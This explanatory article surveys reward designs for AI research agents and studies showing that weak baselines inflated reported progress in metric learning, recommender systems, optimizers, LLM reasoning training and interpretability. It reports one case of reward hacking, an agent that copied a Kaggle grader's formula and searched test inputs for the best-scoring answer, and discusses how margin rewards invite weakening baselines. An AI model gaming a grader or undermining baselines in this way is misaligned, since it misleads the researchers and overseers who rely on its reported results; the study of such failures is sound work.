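# Rewarding AI research agents for beating a baseline, and the problem of weak baselines in machine learning

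## What does it mean to reward a research agent for beating a baseline?

A research agent is an AI system that proposes methods, writes the code, runs the experiments and reports the results. Machine learning suits these agents because its experiments run entirely on a computer. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) lists agents that search for better machine-learning code, curate training data and try to improve themselves. Developers who want to train or compare research agents need a number that rises when the research gets better. One candidate comes from machine-learning papers, which usually compare a new method with a baseline (an existing or simple method) and report how much higher the new method scores.

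A new method can beat a baseline because the method is good or because the baseline is weak. A baseline is weak if it scores below what the baseline method would reach with reasonable care, or if the comparison leaves out a stronger known alternative. An agent rewarded for the difference in scores gets the same reward for the same difference, whichever the cause.

### Tuning, and the data it needs

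A model learns by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to fit a set of examples. Researchers have to choose other settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts. These include the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the size of the model and the length of the run. Good values differ between methods and datasets, so researchers tune them by trying several settings and keeping the one that scores best. A method's tuning budget is the number of settings they try for it, or the compute they use to try them.

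The scores have to come from data that the model did not train on, so researchers usually split their data in three. The model learns from the training data, the researcher compares settings on the validation data, and the test data are not used until every choice is final. Separate test data are needed because the best of fifty settings owes part of its lead to luck on the validation data, and that luck does not carry over to new examples. Benchmarks for research agents use a similar split. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews one such benchmark, MLRC-Bench, which is a set of seven research competitions. The agent picks a version of its code by its score on development data, another name for validation data, and a hidden test then decides the result.

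### From a score to a change in the model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward is a single score given at the end of an attempt, so it doesn't identify which steps were good. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which trains a model to repair scientific code, describes attempts that run for tens of turns and tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) before they are scored.

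A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same task with one another. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, use it on agents that build machine-learning models. An attempt with reward r_i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose four attempts score 74, 72, 70 and 68. The mean is 71, so the algorithm reinforces the first two and makes the other two less likely.

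In reinforcement learning, "baseline" can also mean a value that the algorithm subtracts from the reward to steady the learning. *CUDA-L1* (2025) uses the word this way when it mentions baseline subtraction in REINFORCE, an older algorithm, and μ serves a similar purpose in GRPO. The problem of weak baselines is only about the other sense, a method used for comparison.

A score can be used for purposes other than training. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models propose ideas for training other language models, and an automated system coded and ran the ideas. They used much the same measurements in three ways.

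- **Benchmark result.** They sampled 50 ideas from each of several models and compared the average and best scores. The numbers inform a human reader and go no further.
- **Selection rule in a search.** They kept the ideas that scored above the baseline, put them back into the prompt and asked for variants. The model's weights stayed as they were.
- **Training reward.** They updated the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model, with validation accuracy as the reward on one problem and the reciprocal of the loss (a measure of error) on the other. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same experiments, adds that ideas whose code failed to run got 0.

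A bad comparison in a benchmark misleads people who read the results table. In a search, it lets poor ideas survive, though the harm mostly stops when the search ends. In training, the model can learn to make bad comparisons habitually, and it may keep making them on tasks that the designer never checked.

### Raw score, rank and margin

The simplest reward is the raw score. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 12 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The reward was the score from the competition's grader, with the sign flipped where lower is better. A complete failure earned −10, and a program that got part of the way earned a little credit. After one to three days of training per task, the small model did better on 8 of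 the 12 tasks than much larger models that had only been prompted. The comparison somewhat favors the small model, because the grader that supplied the reward also graded the final solutions, and Yang and colleagues reported the best of 128. The test data therefore served as validation data.

They also saw that rewarding a raw score can teach an agent to exploit the scoring formula. One task asked for the phrase in a tweet that carries its sentiment. The agent used no machine learning. It wrote the scoring formula into its program and searched each test input for the phrase that scored best.

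A later system, described in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026), keeps the performance score but subtracts a penalty for the time the agent's program takes to run. Tian and Yang used this reward to train a 4-billion-parameter model on 22 Kaggle tasks.

Raw scores do not add up across tasks, since an accuracy of 0.9 and an error of 0.4 share no scale. Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-Dojo*, a collection of more than 200 Kaggle competitions, therefore reward the agent's rank among the humans who entered. A submission in position p on a leaderboard of N gets

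s = 1 − p/N,

so 30th place out of 200 earns 0.85. Kaggle keeps a public and a private leaderboard, and the reward averages the two. Qiang and colleagues say that a higher raw score always means a higher rank score. That is not quite right, because an improvement that overtakes nobody leaves p where it was, but on a long leaderboard the steps are small. Medals are far coarser. In the experiments of *MLE-World* (2026), 12 of 17 Kaggle tasks never yielded a gold medal, while a single task with a short leaderboard yielded more than half of all golds.

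MLE-Dojo sets aside 150 tasks for training, but its own experiments only test eight existing models.

A margin reward subtracts the baseline's score from the new method's:

R = S(method) − S(baseline).

Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Scientist World*, score agents this way on problems taken from published papers. The baseline is the paper's own method as reproduced by other AI agents, so a score of 0 means the agent matched the paper and a negative score means it did worse. They use the margin as a benchmark and as the basis for training an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,500 research ideas already tested in experiments.

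According to *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026), earlier reinforcement learning for agents that write GPU kernels (small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics processors) rewarded the speed-up over a baseline, which is a ratio rather than a difference. *CUDA Agent* uses a stepped reward instead. A kernel gets −1 if its results are wrong and 1 if they are correct. A correct kernel gets 2 if it runs more than 5% faster than PyTorch, the standard software library, in its ordinary "eager" mode, and 3 if it also beats PyTorch's optimising compiler, torch.compile, by more than 5%. Zhou and colleagues do something similar for machine-learning engineering. When their system builds a practice task, it runs several simple methods on it and turns their results into thresholds named after Kaggle's tiers, from median to gold. Passing all of them earns 0.6 of a maximum reward of 1.0.

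Researchers have trained models with either the raw score or the margin over the baseline as the reward. MLE-Dojo also offers rank as a training reward, but reports using it only in tests. Si and colleagues' search selects ideas by whether they beat the baseline, which is a cruder measure than the margin because it ignores by how much.

A margin still leaves open whether 4 points is a lot. The normalised score answers that with a second, higher reference r, often the best human result:

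(s − b) / (r − b),

where s is the new method's score and b the baseline's. It gives the share of the distance from baseline to reference that the method covers. MLRC-Bench scores agents on a scale of this kind in testing, and they can fall below zero. The results of Si and colleagues show how it reads. On the time needed to train a small language model to a set quality, the baseline took 35.9 minutes, the agent's best recipe 19.7 and the best human recipe 2.1, which gives 0.48. On the accuracy of a model for mathematics the figures were 48.0%, 69.4% and 68.8%, which gives 1.03. The formula needs no change where lower is better, because both signs flip.

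### How four points become half a point

In an invented example, an agent proposes a new training method that scores 74 on the test data. The baseline, run with the learning rate that came with its code, scores 70, so R = 4. Someone then tries ten learning rates for the baseline, picks the best on the validation data, and gets 73.5 on the test data, which lowers R to 0.5. With a human reference of 80, the normalised score drops from 0.40 to about 0.08.

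| | Before tuning the baseline | After |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 74 | 74 |
| Baseline | 70 | 73.5 |
| Margin | 4 | 0.5 |
| Normalised score (reference 80) | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The new method is the same in both columns, so a raw-score reward would have been 74 both times, and the agent's rank among human entrants would not have changed. Only rewards that contain b change. Under the margin, lowering the baseline by one point increases the reward as much as raising the method's score by one point. The normalised score also rises when the baseline falls, but here it rises less than it would for a one-point gain in the method. It would go from 0.40 to about 0.45 if the baseline fell to 69, and to 0.50 if the method rose to 75.

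GPU kernels are a real counterpart, with a stronger baseline in place of a tuned one. Dai and colleagues found that their trained agent's kernels ran on average 2.60 times as fast as PyTorch's eager mode and 2.11 times as fast as torch.compile. On the easiest set of problems, kernels by Kimi K2, a weaker model, were 1.43 times as fast as eager mode but 1.00 times as fast as torch.compile, so the choice of baseline determined whether there was any gain. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) also reports generally lower success figures for all models against torch.compile, and adds that trivial changes that slightly beat eager mode typically fail to beat the compiled version.

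Whether a weak baseline also distorts what an agent learns depends on the algorithm. Subtracting a fixed baseline of 70 from the four earlier scores of 74, 72, 70 and 68 gives rewards of 4, 2, 0 and −2. Their mean is 1, and each attempt is as far from the mean as before, so GRPO would make the same update with a baseline of 70, a baseline of 73.5 or none. Something close to this happened in the training run of Lu and colleagues, who standardised rewards within each paper. For the 777 ideas whose reward was the held-out test score alone, the paper's own result did not affect the comparison.

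So a constant weak baseline can make benchmark results look impressive without affecting this kind of training. A weak baseline can affect training when rewards are stepped, because the baseline then determines which attempts reach the threshold. It can also affect training when its score can vary between attempts, such as when the agent runs the baseline itself.

### Why designers want it anyway

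A program can compute the margin over a baseline without an expert by running both methods and subtracting one score from the other. The alternative is to ask people or language models how good the research looks, but their ratings are a poor guide to results. Zhang and colleagues report that in MLRC-Bench, ratings of how innovative the agents' methods were had a correlation of −0.06 with how well those methods worked. The ratings may be sound measures of novelty, but they cannot replace running the experiment.

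The margin's other attraction is that it makes results comparable across tasks, but it does so only partly. A margin of zero always means that the agent did no better than the baseline, but a gain of one point may take an afternoon's work on one problem and a year's on another. Dai and colleagues stopped using raw speed-up as a reward partly because it favoured kernels that were easy to accelerate. Further corrections try to make gains more comparable, such as dividing the margin by r − b or, as Lu and colleagues do, by the spread of gains that a fixed group of models achieved. These corrections don't fix a baseline b that is too low.

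The value of a margin therefore depends on three decisions about the baseline: which one to use, how to run it, and how to tune it. The first determines whether the comparison includes torch.compile at all, the second whether the baseline gets working code and its full training time, and the third whether the 70 becomes 73.5. In most published papers, the group that invented the new method makes all three decisions. The designer of a reward can leave them to the agent, make them in advance, or give them to someone who benefits from a strong baseline.

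## How much published progress disappeared once the baselines were tuned?

Several groups of researchers have repeated published machine learning comparisons after tuning the baselines more carefully than the original papers had. In metric learning and recommender systems, most of the claimed progress disappeared. For methods of training language models faster, claimed speed-ups of up to 2 times shrank to between 1.1 and 1.4 times. Some gains remained in nearly every re-evaluation.

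Two early studies compared models after tuning them all equally. In 2017 Melis, Dyer and Blunsom retested the LSTM, a 1990s design for networks that process text, which newer designs had overtaken at predicting the next word. They tuned old and new designs with the same automatic search, and the LSTM performed best. In 2018 Lucic and colleagues compared variants of generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. After tuning each variant extensively, they found no evidence that any was consistently better than the 2014 original.

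### Metric learning

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together and different ones far apart, which helps with image search and face recognition. Much of the research is about the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The contrastive loss, from 2006, pulls matching pairs of images to within one set distance and pushes non-matching pairs beyond another. Many later papers reported more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss.

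Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, tested 13 losses, plus one loss combined with a rule for picking useful examples. They used the same pretrained network, output size, image cropping and optimizer (the rule that updates the weights) for every loss. They tuned each loss's hyperparameters automatically for 50 rounds on validation data, then did ten final training runs for each.

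On a set of bird photographs, the contrastive loss found a correct nearest match for 68.1% of images, the highest figure of any loss. On cars it reached 81.8%, against 85.5% for the best loss, and on product photographs 73.1%, against 76.2%. The newer losses helped on two of the three datasets, but only by three or four points.

The old method had looked so bad partly because papers copied its low scores from earlier papers. Some of these scores seem to come from one 2016 paper, whose code used only a small part of the information in each batch of images. For another old method, the triplet loss, the same code set a hyperparameter to 1 when the best value is around 0.1. Most later papers cited the low numbers without running the old losses themselves.

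Musgrave and colleagues also found faults unrelated to tuning. One widely cited paper from 2017 used a stronger pretrained network than its competitors, and that network was 8 to 10 points ahead before any metric learning. Most papers had no validation data and chose their settings by the test score. On a dataset with many classes, networks with random weights scored between 73% and 81% by one popular measure.

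Testing every method with the same settings can also make a comparison unfair. A loss function called FastAP scored lowest on the bird dataset with batches of 32 images, but matched the others when the batch size rose to 256.

### Recommender systems and the Netflix Prize

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) avoided singling out weak-looking papers by collecting every long paper from four conference series between 2015 and 2018 that used deep learning to recommend a short list of items. They could reproduce the results of 7 of the 18 papers with the authors' own code and data. For comparison, they tried 35 settings for each of several simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked. Simple methods often did better than the neural network for 6 of the 7 papers.

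In the worst case, on a dataset of product reviews, a neural network put the right item in its top five 42% of the time. A list of the most popular items, the same for everyone, did so 54% of the time. The paper introducing it had reported that the network beat every baseline it was compared with.

The seventh network, Mult-VAE, beat the simplest methods by 10 to 20%. Its lead over SLIM, a linear method from 2011, was at most 5% and disappeared on one measure. A larger study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

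A method that was tested against weak baselines can also become a weak baseline itself. One of the seven networks had become a standard baseline for later papers, although older, simpler methods beat it on both of its datasets. A paper that improves on such a network may still perform worse than those methods.

The comparison was uneven in that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned the simple methods afresh but kept the neural networks at the settings their inventors had published. That is reasonable on the same datasets, where the inventors had every reason to tune well, but it is unclear how much retuning the networks would have improved their results.

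In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) studied a single benchmark that had seemed well run, MovieLens 10M, where models predict film ratings left out of their training data. Models are scored by root mean square error (RMSE), roughly the typical size of an error in stars, so lower is better. Between 2013 and 2017, the RMSE reported in papers at leading conferences fell from 0.7815 to 0.7634.

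Their baselines included matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each film by a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. The published scores for it were inconsistent. Two papers had run essentially the same version under different names and got 0.8256 and 0.803. A Bayesian version, which averages over many plausible lists, had worked best in an earlier competition but ranked near the bottom here. Rendle and colleagues reran both versions.

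| Method | Published RMSE | RMSE when re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix factorisation | 0.8256 and 0.803 | 0.7720 |
| Bayesian matrix factorisation | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| Bayesian, with dates and viewing records added | none | 0.7485 |
| Best new method, 2017 | 0.7634 | not re-run |

The Bayesian version matched the best new method. Additions known for about a decade improved it by a further 0.015, nearly as much as four years of published progress. However, these additions used the list of films each user had rated, including those in the test data (though not the ratings themselves), and that helped slightly.

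These results took only modest tuning. For ordinary matrix factorisation, Rendle and colleagues tried eight combinations of two hyperparameters. They knew from experience which ranges to search, and they had enough compute to represent each user and film with a long list of numbers. A lack of that experience probably held earlier researchers back more than a lack of compute.

Much of the experience came from the Netflix Prize, which ended in 2009. Netflix offered a million dollars to the first team to beat the RMSE of its own recommender by 10%. The first results for matrix factorisation were poor there too. Over the competition, reported scores for the basic method on one hidden dataset improved from 0.9094 to 0.8985. That is about as much as the leading entry improved in a year, from 0.8712 to 0.8616. By the end, the competitors had a good idea of what the method could do. The methods that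 did best in the Prize also did best on MovieLens ten years later.

Rendle and colleagues attribute the contrast to incentives. The Netflix Prize rewarded low error no matter how old the method was, so improving a known method was the surest way up the leaderboard. Academic authors need something new, because a good score from an old method is hard to publish. In the terms used for research agents, the Prize rewarded the raw score, while academic publishing rewards something close to the margin over the baseline.

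The usual safeguards did not catch the problem. Many of the MovieLens papers reported small standard deviations, but a standard deviation measures how much a result varies within one set-up, not whether the set-up is good. Sharing code doesn't expose a bad set-up either, because anyone who reruns it gets the same poor baseline. Even a hyperparameter search can miss things that experts do without thinking, like shuffling the data or stopping training early.

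Nobody re-tuned the newer methods, and Rendle and colleagues accept that these might also improve with tuning. The results therefore don't show that matrix factorisation is better.

### Out-of-date scores in graph learning

Rerunning experiments is slow, so the studies above cover a few dozen methods at most. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used a much larger sample by comparing published numbers with one another. Graph machine learning deals with linked data, such as atoms joined by bonds or papers that cite each other. Ritzert used language models to read the results tables of 885 peer-reviewed papers, and had collected 27,723 results on 111 datasets by October 2026. Ritzert then looked for scores significantly below what another paper had already reported for the same method on the same dataset.

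The study found at least one out-of-date result in 67.1% of papers. Among individual results, the share was 16.8%, or 24.8% counting better scores that appeared later. The share of papers is much higher because a table has many entries. If 16.8% of entries were out of date at random, a table with six entries would have a 67% chance of containing at least one. The 16.8% figure is therefore the better guide to how often any one comparison is weak.

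Ritzert also estimated how much the old numbers matter, using

|paper − corpus| / |paper − best|,

where "paper" is the score in the table, "corpus" is the best score on record for the same method, and "best" is the best score on record for any method. The ratio gives the share of the baseline's distance to the top that disappears once the better score goes in. It was at least a half in 38.5% of cases. For a group of datasets called the Long Range Graph Benchmark, that rose to 75%. On one of them, a simple graph network now holds the record, although the paper that introduced the dataset had given it a much lower score. The low scores on this benchmark had made graph transformers, a newer design, look better than they were.

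Some baselines were stronger than most authors seemed to realise. One was the multilayer perceptron, a plain network that ignores the links in a graph. On a small dataset called Cornell, its best known score beat every other kind of method in 57.3% of the papers that used the dataset.

Part of the 67.1% is probably spurious. The analysis matches methods by name, but one author's version may have extras that another's lacks, and the program can mix up results from different test procedures. The best of many published scores is also partly due to luck, and Ritzert did not correct for the number of comparisons. Other errors make the figure too low. In a check on ten papers, the program missed about a third of the results, so it must have overlooked some better scores.

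A more basic limit is that Ritzert counted weak baselines but did not work out how many new methods would lose their lead against stronger ones. The study offers some support for the lesson of the Netflix Prize, because out-of-date scores were less common on a set of benchmarks with a maintained leaderboard, where authors can look up the best result.

### Simple formulas against models of the cell

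More tuning will not fix a comparison that leaves out the strongest alternative. A recent example comes from biology, where researchers can switch genes on or off in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Foundation models, large networks pretrained on data from millions of cells, were supposed to predict those changes without anyone running the experiment.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models. For cells with two altered genes, their baseline was

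ŷ = y_A + y_B − y_0,

where y_A and y_B are the activity levels measured after changing one gene alone, and y_0 is the activity in untouched cells. The formula simply adds the two effects and uses no data from cells with two altered genes. The deep-learning models trained on 100 experiments with one gene and 62 with two, and then had to predict another 62 pairs. All of them had substantially larger errors than the formula.

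A second test covered single genes that were missing from the training data. None of the deep-learning models tested consistently beat a baseline that predicted the average of the training experiments for every gene.

The papers that introduced these models had compared them with weak baselines. One was CPA, a model that was not designed for unseen genes. The paper on scGPT, a foundation model, also used a linear baseline, but it was apparently set up to predict no change for any unseen gene.

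To guard against the opposite mistake, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to review their code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it worsened CPA's score, so the published results use the original code.

They also found that a linear model pretrained on gene-switching experiments in a different cell line consistently beat everything else. Pretraining on these experiments helped, while pretraining on large general collections of cells added little.

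Others have reached similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, found a simple baseline that beat the best deep-learning models. In *Systema*, which covers ten datasets, simple averages did about as well as three established models. But the dispute continues. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reports that foundation models do better on some measures in newer benchmarks. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also used only four datasets, all from cancer cells.

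Physics has a similar problem on a larger scale. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites McGreivy and Hakim, who looked at 76 papers on machine learning for partial differential equations, which describe things like heat and air flow. All 76 reported that machine learning was faster than ordinary numerical methods, but 60 of them under-reported how well the numerical methods do.

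### AdamW against its challengers

AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and many papers have reported faster ones. Most of the computing for a language model goes into its first, longest stage of training, so an optimizer that halved the computing for that stage would be very valuable.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) first examined the baseline, AdamW. Several of the papers proposing new optimizers had taken AdamW's settings from the 2020 recipe for GPT-3. On a model with about 100 million parameters, a better learning rate alone made AdamW up to 2 times as fast, which matches the speed-up claimed for many of the new optimizers.

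They then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives in the same way. Starting near the inventors' own settings, they varied one hyperparameter at a time and kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no change did. They defined the speed-up as the amount of training data AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer needed.

No alternative optimizer achieved more than a 1.4-times speedup over tuned AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, did well on small models, but their speedup fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, it had no visible effect on ordinary benchmarks, where models trained with Muon averaged 66.98% and models trained with AdamW averaged 67.15%.

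Giving every optimizer the same hyperparameters would not have been fairer, because their best settings differ. Lion works best with a weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights a little at each step) of about 0.6, while AdamW works best with about 0.1.

A baseline can be weak even when researchers tune it in good faith. The developers of the Sophia optimizer tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data, and AdamW needs a much lower rate on such data. When Wen and colleagues shuffled the data properly, they found no significant speed-up from Sophia on models with fewer than half a billion parameters.

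The decline in speedup with model size is disputed. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) gives rules for adjusting hyperparameters as models grow. With those rules, the optimizers Muon, Soap and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

Wen and colleagues estimated the settings for their largest models from smaller ones, and they checked the estimate with a full search for AdamW but not for Muon. If the estimate was worse for Muon, their comparison understated Muon's gain over AdamW. The two studies also trained on different data, so it's hard to say which is right about large models, though both support some gain.

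### Reinforcement learning on language models

The newest re-evaluations concern reinforcement learning that teaches language models to reason, mostly about mathematics. The baseline is often the same model before training. It needs little tuning, but a fair test requires a suitable prompt, an output limit long enough for the model to finish its answer, and a program that can recognise a correct answer.

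In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers. Most reported a score for the starting model well below what its developers or independent testers had measured. In quite a few, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when tested properly. One of the papers, *Spurious Rewards*, had attracted attention for reporting that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, by 21.4 points from about 49%. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the same model at 64.3% before this training, which would leave a gain of about 6 points.

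However, that subtraction combines scores from two different test set-ups, and a better set-up might have raised the trained model's score too. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not test the trained models themselves. Their comparison shows that the claimed gains are unproven, but not how large the true gains are.

Hochlehnert and colleagues did test both sides, using models anyone can download. They ran every model on the same software, chose the best answer-generation settings for each, and repeated the small tests ten times. Repetition matters because AIME'24, a popular test, has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Scores varied by up to 15 points when only the random seed changed.

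The models below all started from the same small, 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The figures are percentages of problems solved, and the AIME'25 problems are from the following year's contest.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS (three versions) | 28.9 to 31.3 | 21.3 to 24.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |

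Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement from Open-RS, despite its developers' reported gains of 10 to 15%. FastCuRL improved on the 2024 problems but much less on the newer ones. DeepScaleR was the only model in this group whose improvement they judged robust.

Training produced bigger gains when it started from a less finished model. Oat-Zero, a training method, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 64.3% to 79.4%, a gain of about 15 points. But Qwen's developers already offered a version trained to follow instructions that scored 82.9%, so against that baseline Oat-Zero is 3.5 points worse.

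Some methods mix reinforcement learning with imitation of worked solutions. A natural baseline for them is supervised fine-tuning, which trains on worked solutions alone. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces the apparent advantage of two mixed methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT, to bugs in the software that ran the baseline. One bug let only the first part of each batch of examples affect the model's weights. The paper traces that of a third method, SRFT, to poorly chosen hyperparameters for the baseline.

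After these bugs were fixed, supervised fine-tuning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning beat the mixed methods on mathematics. SRFT still led on tasks outside mathematics, 62.5 to 59.9. Such bugs are easy to overlook because researchers whose own method wins have little reason to check the baseline's code for errors.

### The choice of fields, and some gains that survived

The figures above are not a failure rate for machine learning as a whole, because the fields weren't chosen at random. Researchers tend to re-run comparisons where they already suspect trouble. Graph learning had a long history of complaints before Ritzert began, and published results for the MovieLens baselines contradicted one another. A study that finds a field's results sound is probably also harder to publish, for much the same reason that a good score from an old method is hard to publish.

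Re-evaluators also have an incentive to report that gains disappeared, because a dramatic collapse makes a better paper than a small correction. They decide how much effort goes into the new method and how much into the baselines. FastAP's batch size and the dispute over Muon show how those choices can put a new method at a disadvantage.

Several gains held up. Soap's inventors tuned AdamW separately before comparing the two optimizers, and Wen and colleagues found that the 1.4-times speedup claimed for Soap was among the most accurate claims. DeepScaleR kept a lead of about 8 points over its starting model on both AIME'24 and AIME'25. Supervised fine-tuning on the reasoning of larger models produced bigger gains in tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. One model trained this way, OpenThinker, solved 30.5% of the AIME'24 problems, against 12.3% for the instruction-following model it started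 from, and 26.0% against 7.3% on AIME'25.

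## Which alignment and interpretability methods did simple baselines match?

Sparse autoencoders are one of the most popular tools for studying what happens inside a language model. In 2025 several groups compared them with much simpler methods, and the simpler methods mostly did better. Written instructions were better than autoencoders at changing a model's output, and ordinary classifiers were usually at least as good at detecting a known concept. These tests all used concepts the researchers had picked in advance, but defenders of autoencoders say the tool's main use is to find concepts nobody has thought to look for.

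### Probes, autoencoders and steering

Each layer of a language model represents every token of a text as a list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict whether the text has some property, such as harmful intent, with weights learned from labelled examples.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns without labels. It approximates the activations x by a sum,

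x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where b and the directions d stay fixed after training, and the amounts z change from token to token. There are often tens of thousands of directions, and training penalises the network for using more than a few at once. Each direction, together with its amount, is a latent. Researchers hope that a latent matches a single concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They usually have a language model label it by reading the passages where it is most active.

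Activation steering changes what a model writes by adding a multiple of some direction to its activations as it generates text. The direction can come from an autoencoder or from labelled examples. Larger multiples make the model worse at following the user's instruction.

### Steering with a prompt

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from the published labels of existing autoencoders, so each had a latent that supposedly matched it. Methods that need labelled data got 144 examples per concept, half of them containing the concept.

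For steering, a language model rated each output from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so one very low rating lowers it sharply. For the prompt baseline, another language model wrote an instruction to work the concept into the reply. A second simple baseline, difference in means, subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result to steer the model.

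The detection score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, the new method of Wu and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
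| Autoencoder, latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen with labelled data | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |

The word-count classifier detected concepts far better than the labelled latents did, without using the model's internals. This is partly because a language model wrote the test texts, and such texts have statistical quirks that a word-count classifier can use.

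Bad labels explain most of the autoencoders' poor detection. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the latent that best separated the training examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that the published labels lean towards single words and miss more abstract concepts. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering, however.

Prompting also beat fine-tuning, which is not an interpretability method. On the larger model, the best fine-tuning method scored 0.77 and prompting scored 1.07. On the smaller model, fine-tuning all the weights scored 0.68 on the 20 concepts tested, and prompting scored 0.71. The fine-tuned models had only 72 examples of each concept to learn from, so these results are weak evidence about the large training runs that developers use for alignment. For the narrower task of getting a model to bring up a topic, an instruction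 worked better than fine-tuning and required no training.

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, a 2026 paper about training steering vectors, replicated the prompting result. A new set of steering prompts, averaging 93 tokens, scored 1.079 on the 9-billion-parameter model, almost the same as the original figure.

### A partial rebuttal from 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated autoencoders. Instead of the published labels, they used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts by topic. They matched each tag to latents that were active on posts with that tag and kept the 50 best matches per forum. They also tried 20 steering strengths for each latent, compared with 14 in the original benchmark.

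On several forums, the autoencoders then steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored roughly 0.6 on the larger model. Prompting still did better, but most of its lead over steering disappeared on the rating for the presence of the concept alone. So an autoencoder's directions can produce the concepts they are supposed to represent, at least when the labels are accurate.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the earlier paper, which had measured it on different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, possibly because the new labels were simpler, and LoRA might have improved as well. Metric-learning researchers made the same mistake when they copied old scores for the contrastive loss. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the best matches, so their result does not apply to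 a concept chosen at random.

They also object that prompting has an unfair advantage, because developers trained the model to follow instructions. That is a good reason not to use the benchmark to judge how well autoencoders describe a model. The objection matters less to someone who only wants the output, and Jørgensen and Hansen agree that prompting is hard to match in practice. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, mostly useful for checking whether a latent's label is right.

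Steering could still be useful where prompts are unreliable. Wu and colleagues mention that existing control methods are vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. But none of the benchmark's three ratings measures resistance to jailbreaks.

Newer steering methods keep improving on older ones. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) describes a sparse steering method that scored highest on five of six levels of a scale of thinking skills used in education. It scored 0.950 on one level, against 0.907 and 0.752 for two other steering methods, but led by only 1.399 to 1.389 on another. Beating other steering methods does not show that it beats a prompt. At least one newer benchmark, *RealControlBench* (2026), compares six steering methods with both an unmodified model and a prompted model.

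### Do autoencoders make better probes?

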